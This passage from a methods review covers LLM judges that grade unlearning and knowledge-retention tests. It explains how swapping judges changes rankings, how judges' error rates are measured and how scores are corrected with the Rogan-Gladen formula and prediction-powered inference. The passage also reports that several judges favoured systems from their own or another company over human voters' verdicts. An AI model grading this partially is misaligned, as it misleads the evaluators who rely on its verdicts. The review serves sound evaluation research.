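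This is good evidence that a small change to the judge leaves these results intact. It is weaker evidence about other judges, since the two used here both come from Google's Gemini family and may share errors. The scores also match those from the test on historical facts, not RWKU, and they are so far apart that a one-point shift couldn't have changed the order. Comparing DPO and NPO on RWKU would have been a harder test.

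Zeng and colleagues switched the judge from Qwen-Plus to Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another company, and describe the results as highly consistent. On one group of forget-set questions, the Fact Score of a model trained to say "I don't know" changed from 4.77 to 4.67 out of 10. That shift is small, but it exceeds the 0.04-point gap between this model and their own method, SMFA, under Qwen-Plus. Coherence scores moved more, in one case from 8.99 to 9.83, on questions where SMFA's lead had been 0.33 points.

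Bushipaka and colleagues found that the judges they compared mostly preferred the same method. Maccoby and Wang found that theirs mostly gave the same labels, although agreement on labels doesn't directly test whether judges rank methods the same way. In all of these unlearning studies, the main conclusion stayed the same when the judge changed, but there are only a few such studies, and the differences between the best and worst methods were often large.

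Two judges can rank models identically but disagree about how far apart they are. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests how well models explain the inner workings of other models. Judges from OpenAI and Google ranked four models identically for accuracy, but the OpenAI judge put Gemini 12 points ahead of GPT-5.4 (0.85 against 0.73), while the Google judge put it 23 points ahead (0.90 against 0.67). If these had been scores before and after a change, the Google judge would have reported almost twice as much loss as the OpenAI judge. For the quality of the descriptions, the judges disagreed on whether Claude or Gemini came first, though each put them only 0.01 apart.

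Changing the judge can also affect some measures more than others. *Omni-Persona* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions about a particular user. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, most of the eleven models scored lower on answerable questions. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.91 for one overall measure of accuracy and 0.66 for the share of answerable questions that models got right. A program scored the unanswerable questions by keyword, so if the overall measure includes them, part of it couldn't change with the judge.

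### When changing the judge changes the conclusion

The clearest reversals come from tasks where judges choose the better of two responses. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges regrade 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous systems. Han and Kim then ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the one based on human votes.

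| Judge | Kendall's tau | System pairs in a different order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 before the experiment, and the result was 0.67.

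Human voters clearly preferred one system over the other in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of these pairs and got the same remaining pair wrong, so replacing one with the other wouldn't have changed any of these conclusions. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairs, and half of those conclusions contradicted the voters. Whether swapping judges changes the result therefore depends heavily on which two judges the evaluator chooses.

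Some of the judges treated the systems unequally, an error that can reverse a ranking. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than the voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. But the votes reflect taste, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) also finds that changing the judge often reorders models, but it tests marketing ideas, which have no reference answer to limit the judge's own preferences.

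A newer judge isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that accuracy did not reliably improve from one release of the MiniMax model to the next. A different judge was best on each of the paper's three test sets.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which two judges agreed and were both wrong. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, the broad exam-style test. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's score minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points.

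| Subject | True difference | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |

In biology, the judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The value of 1 − a − r is 0 when a judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. For Gemma 3's answers, it was 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with Gemma 4, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Error rates this high suggest that the judges weren't comparing the answers with a key. Both judges underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen, even though Gemma 4 is from the same family as Gemma 3.

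If Qwen's answers had come from a model before a change and Gemma 3's from the same model afterwards, the evaluator would have reported a gain of almost 5 points as a loss of about 12, and a second judge would have appeared to confirm the loss. Both judges' confidence intervals lay entirely below zero, so they would have given no sign of the error, and asking more questions would only have narrowed them around the wrong value.

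In maths, the judges' error rates and the measured scores both differed less between the two models. But the models were almost equally good, so even this smaller bias made one look clearly better. The true difference is often similarly small in a test of needed knowledge, because a careful change to a model should barely alter its retain score.

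## How to check a judge and correct its results

Someone who knows how often a judge errs can calculate the true score from the measured one. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade some of the answers themselves, and the result depends heavily on which answers they grade.

### Fixing the judge and hiding the models

Before grading starts, the evaluator should fix the judge's exact version, its prompt and settings, and the rule that turns its replies into labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate if the judge model changes. Xie and colleagues keep one judge for a whole run, set its randomness to zero and save its name and configuration with the results. It also helps to store every answer, so that if a company withdraws the judge halfway through a study, the evaluator can regrade the original model's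 answers with the replacement.

An evaluator shouldn't measure a prompt's accuracy on the same answers used to choose it. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 labelled answers, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 95%. If the prompts err independently, the best one will appear to be about 98.6% accurate through luck alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for judge scores, therefore recommends checking the chosen configuration again on fresh data.

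A program should remove the model names and shuffle the answers from before and after the change together, both for the judge and for the people who check it. If people grade all the old answers on Monday and all the new ones on Friday, and become stricter during the week, the model will seem to have lost knowledge.

### Having people label a sample

The human graders should see the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the judge's verdict. They need a separate sample for each model and each topic, because the judge's error rates can depend on what it is grading.

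Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, add knowledge from technical handbooks and other texts to language models, and use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. To check the judge, they had experts grade an unmodified Mistral model's answers to questions about the handbooks. The Mistral model answered some with retrieved passages in its prompt and some without.

| How the model answered | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Right answers the judge rejected |
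|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4 of 43 (9%) | 8 of 33 (24%) |
| With passages | 0 of 18 | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The samples are so small that chance could explain either difference. But Bhushan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. Without passages, the model wrote longer and more confusing answers, averaging 196 words instead of 135. The experts also agreed less on these answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66, compared with 0.92). A correction based on such labels moves the score towards the experts' majority opinion, which may be wrong.

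Three experts graded each answer, and a fourth chose the grade when all three disagreed. The experts could also mark a question or its reference answer as too vague or incomplete to use, and did so for 24 of 100 handbook questions. Without this option, they would have had to label answers to faulty questions right or wrong, and some of those labels would have made the judge appear wrong.

Labeling one answer about each of 300 facts is better than labeling 15 answers about each of 20 facts. If the judge makes the same mistake on every phrasing of a question, the 300 answers about 20 facts give only about as much information as 20 independent answers. To allow for such repeated mistakes, Xie and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole dialogues instead of single questions.

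*Right Order, Wrong Scale* also suggests comparing the judge with simple rules based on the words in an answer. In an unlearning test, one such rule could reject every answer that contains "No idea" or "I don't know" and accept all others. If this rule matches human grades almost as often as the judge does, most of the sample was easy to grade, and the evaluator needs more answers that are fluent and nearly right.

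### What a balanced sample measures

In the balanced sample from Xie and colleagues, the annotator agreed with 53 of the judge's 54 acceptances and 45 of its 46 rejections.

These figures show how often each verdict is right, whereas a and r are shares of all wrong and all right answers. To calculate a and r, the evaluator has to weight the two groups by their size in the whole test. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, and v₁ and v₀ are the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are right, then

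p = q v₁ + (1 − q) v₀

a = q(1 − v₁) / (1 − p)

r = (1 − q) v₀ / p,

where p is the true share of right answers. With v₁ = 53/54 and v₀ = 1/46, the error rates depend strongly on q:

| Share of all answers the judge accepts | a | r |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

An evaluator who calculates a and r directly from the balanced sample will get about 2% for both, which is badly wrong if the judge accepts only 5% of the answers in the test. The first formula also gives the true score, so an evaluator who has sampled this way doesn't need a and r to correct the judge's score.

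### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who does know a and r can turn around the formula for the measured score, q = a + (1 − a − r)p. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by 1 − a − r gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − r).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with a = 10% and r = 5% gives a score of 61%, the corrected score is 51/85, or 60%. The correction assumes that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts them only slightly more often, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in a or r can change the corrected score a lot.

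Even with a good judge, a small sample can leave the result very uncertain. In the sample from Xie and colleagues, the judge accepted one of the 46 answers that the annotator marked wrong. If these were a random sample of wrong answers, a, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, would be about 2.2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.1% to 11.5%. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of a model's answers and r, the share of correct answers it rejects, is 2%. The corrected score is then about 8%, but it ranges from about 10% to zero across the interval for a. At the upper end of the interval, the formula gives a negative number, because a judge with a = 11.5% would be expected to accept more than 10% of the answers even if all of them were wrong.

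*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction and gives the approximate variance of the result:

variance = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − r)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Having the judge grade more answers reduces only the first term. With q = 10% and a = r = 2%, an interval of ±2 points requires roughly 170 labelled wrong answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. An interval of ±1 point requires about 690.

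The formula also shows which labels are most useful. On a forget set after successful unlearning, p is small, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from a, and people should mostly label wrong answers. For an accurate judge, the best ratio is approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/q − 1) × √(a/r).

If a and r are equal and the judge accepts 10% of the answers, this means nine wrong answers for every right one. If it accepts 90%, as on a largely intact retain set, this means nine right answers for every wrong one. Since a and r aren't known in advance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind.

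The same paper tests the method in simulations with a poor judge (a = 30%, r = 10%), 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. The intervals around the corrected scores contained the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals around the uncorrected scores almost never contained it, except at a few true scores where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

### When the error rates come from the wrong answers

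A correction can make the result worse if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. In the earlier example of a model that loses no knowledge but starts to hedge, r rises from 5% to 15%, a stays at 10% and the measured score falls from 78% to 70%. With the right rates for each version, both corrected scores are 80% and the false loss disappears. If the evaluator uses the old rates for both versions, the second corrected score is 70.6%, and the false loss grows from 8 points to 9.4.

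The experiments by Bhushan and colleagues show how large this uncertainty can be. On questions about one handbook, a Llama model's score rose about 20 points after training, from 52.4% to 72.2%. People labelled only answers from an unmodified Mistral model, so the judge's error rates on the Llama model's answers are unknown. If the rates for Mistral's answers from memory (a = 9%, r = 24%) applied both before and after training, the true gain would be about 30 points. If training made right answers easier to recognise, so that r fell to 6%, the true gain would be only about 9 points.

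Each topic needs its own error rates for the same reason. Suppose 80% of a retain set is about history and 20% about law, and the model knows 80% of both. The judge accepts 2% of wrong answers in each topic, but rejects 2% of right answers in history and 30% in law, so r averages 7.6% over the whole set. An evaluator who uses this average for both topics will get corrected scores of 85% in history and 60% in law, and report a weakness in law that doesn't exist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests correcting such groups separately before combining them, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes another estimator that can allow for error rates that differ between groups.

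If a and r are the same before and after, a loss is simpler to correct than a single score, and uncertainty about a matters much less. The evaluator can divide the measured drop by 1 − a − r. If q falls from 78% to 61%, raising a from 5% to 15% changes the corrected drop only from 18.9 to 21.3 points.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a score without estimating a and r. People grade a random sample of the answers that the judge has graded, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the human and judge grades to the judge's overall score:

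p = q + average of (human grade − judge grade)

Suppose a judge accepts 3,000 of 10,000 answers, or 30%. People grade 200 of the 10,000, rejecting 10 that the judge accepted and accepting 4 that it rejected. The human score on those 200 is (10 − 4)/200, or 3 percentage points, lower than the judge's, so the corrected score is 27%. Its 95% interval is about ±3.8 points. The 200 human grades alone would give an interval of about ±6.2 points, and narrowing it to ±3.8 without the judge would take about 540 human grades.

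A refined version, known as PPI++, starts from the human grades and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

p = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

If the judge accepts more answers in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains too many right answers, so the formula lowers the human score. The number λ sets the judge's weight. At 0 the formula ignores the judge, and at 1 it is essentially the simpler method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that, for yes-or-no grades in large samples, the best choice of λ makes the result as precise as the data allow. It also shows that even the simpler method has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

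This advantage depends on the labelled answers being a random sample of the answers under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, as it does when the labels were made before the model lost knowledge. Suppose a = 10% and r = 5% throughout, and unlearning reduces the true score from 80% to 20%. The judge will report 27% for the unlearned model. Its score for the original model was 2 points too low, so an evaluator who reuses those labels will add 2 points and get 29%, which is further from the true score. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (27 − 10)/85, or 20%.

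If people have labelled a random sample of outputs from each version of the model, prediction-powered inference is the better choice. If the labels come from other outputs, the Rogan-Gladen correction is safer, provided the judge's error rates are the same on those outputs as on the ones being evaluated. That assumption is hard to defend after unlearning, which changes how a model writes as well as what it knows. Having people label outputs from the changed model avoids this problem.

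### How many labels a judge can save

If people have to label answers anyway, an evaluator may wonder whether the judge is worth using. With a random sample and an unlimited supply of judged answers, the variance formula for PPI++ implies that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed to a fraction

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the human grades. Like kappa, ρ falls when right answers are rare. The table applies the formulas to a judge with a = r = 2%. It shows how many labels each method needs to be as precise as 100 human labels without a judge.

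| Share of answers that are right | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | 19 | 24 |
| 2% | 52 | 109 |
| 0.5% | 81 | 427 |

When half of the answers are right, this judge replaces more than nine-tenths of the human labelling. When 2% are right, it makes as many errors as there are right answers. Any judge with that ratio of errors to right answers reduces the number of human labels needed by less than half, even with the best weighting. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels without a judge, because it uses the labels only to estimate a and r, not to estimate the score directly.

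The limit applies to labels chosen at random, so an evaluator can partly avoid it by choosing which answers to check. If the judge accepts only 40 of 1,000 answers on a forget set, a person can read all 40 and remove every false acceptance. A sample of the other 960 will then show whether the judge has missed many correct answers. But even if people find no correct answers in a sample of 300, up to about 1% of the 960, or roughly ten, could still be correct.

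*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. If a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers at the same rate, the correction can help only when that rate is below about 15% and right answers are neither too rare nor too common. Judges that compare short answers with a reference usually have error rates this low, but right answers on a forget set are often too rare or too common.

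Measuring a loss is harder than measuring one score because the uncertainties of both scores add up. Suppose again that a model loses no knowledge but starts to hedge, and that people label 200 random answers from each version. The interval for the loss is about ±7.8 points with human labels alone, ±7.5 with the Rogan-Gladen correction, ±6.0 with simple prediction-powered inference and ±5.3 with PPI++.

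Labelling answers to the same 200 questions for both versions can help more than any of these corrections. If a tenth of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the interval from human labels alone shrinks to about ±4.4 points. The evaluator can combine this pairing with prediction-powered inference by correcting the change on each question instead of correcting the two scores separately. Adding more judges can't replace human labels, because combining judges doesn't remove the errors they share.

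### Checks that need no judge

An evaluator can also compare the judge's result with a measure that doesn't use a judge. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, did this kind of comparison between two such measures. They wanted to know how far the damage from unlearning spreads, and built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia texts each, taken from ten subject areas. After each round of unlearning, they measured perplexity on the forget set, on other texts about the same subject and on texts about different subjects. The increase is

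ratio = perplexity after unlearning / perplexity before.

Across two models and three unlearning methods, the average ratio was always highest on the forget set and lowest on the other subjects. But a model with higher perplexity doesn't necessarily answer fewer questions correctly. Su and colleagues therefore wrote multiple-choice questions based on the texts and tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on them, before and after unlearning by gradient ascent. The model had to answer without seeing the texts.

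| Texts | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy rank the damage in the same order. This agreement is useful evidence because the two measures have different weaknesses. Perplexity can rise when only the model's style has suffered, and a multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. But the measures differ on the size of the damage. Perplexity more than doubled on unrelated subjects, while accuracy there fell by only 2.9 points.

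The difference between 3.6 and 2.9 points is also too small to be strong evidence. If 15% of the answers changed between right and wrong, reliably distinguishing the two falls would take more than 20,000 questions in each group. The larger fall on the forget set is more convincing. Su and colleagues tested only one model and one unlearning method in this way, and they don't claim that perplexity would match answer accuracy in general.

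The Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct a multiple-choice score for lucky guesses. If the model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it gets about 25% of those questions right by chance (a = 25%). Assuming it always answers correctly when it does know (r = 0), a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%.

If a judge finds the most damage on unrelated subjects, but perplexity and multiple-choice scores both show the most damage on the forget set, someone should read the answers before trusting the judge. The disagreement doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, since a model may recognise a fact in a list of options even if it can no longer produce that fact itself. When a fact is a single number, a program can check the answers directly.

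### What to report

*JudgeMoE* (2026) argues that the scoring procedure is part of the measurement, so readers need to know the range of possible scores and how the evaluator extracted them from the judge's output. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* asks researchers to state whether a language model graded answers, annotated other text or did both. For a test of lost knowledge, a report should state:

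- which facts and which versions of the model the result covers, and how the evaluator chose and checked the reference answers;
- the judge's exact version, prompt, settings, possible labels and extraction rule, and how many answers it failed to grade;
- how the evaluator drew the human-labelled sample, how many right and wrong answers it contained for each model and topic, and whether any of them helped to choose the prompt;
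- how many people graded each answer, how often they agreed, and whether they could see the judge's verdict or the model's name;
- the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each model and topic, with their intervals;
- the raw and corrected scores before and after the change, the method of correction, and an interval for the loss that treats different phrasings of one fact as related;
- the number of questions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right;
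- the result of at least one check that didn't use a judge.
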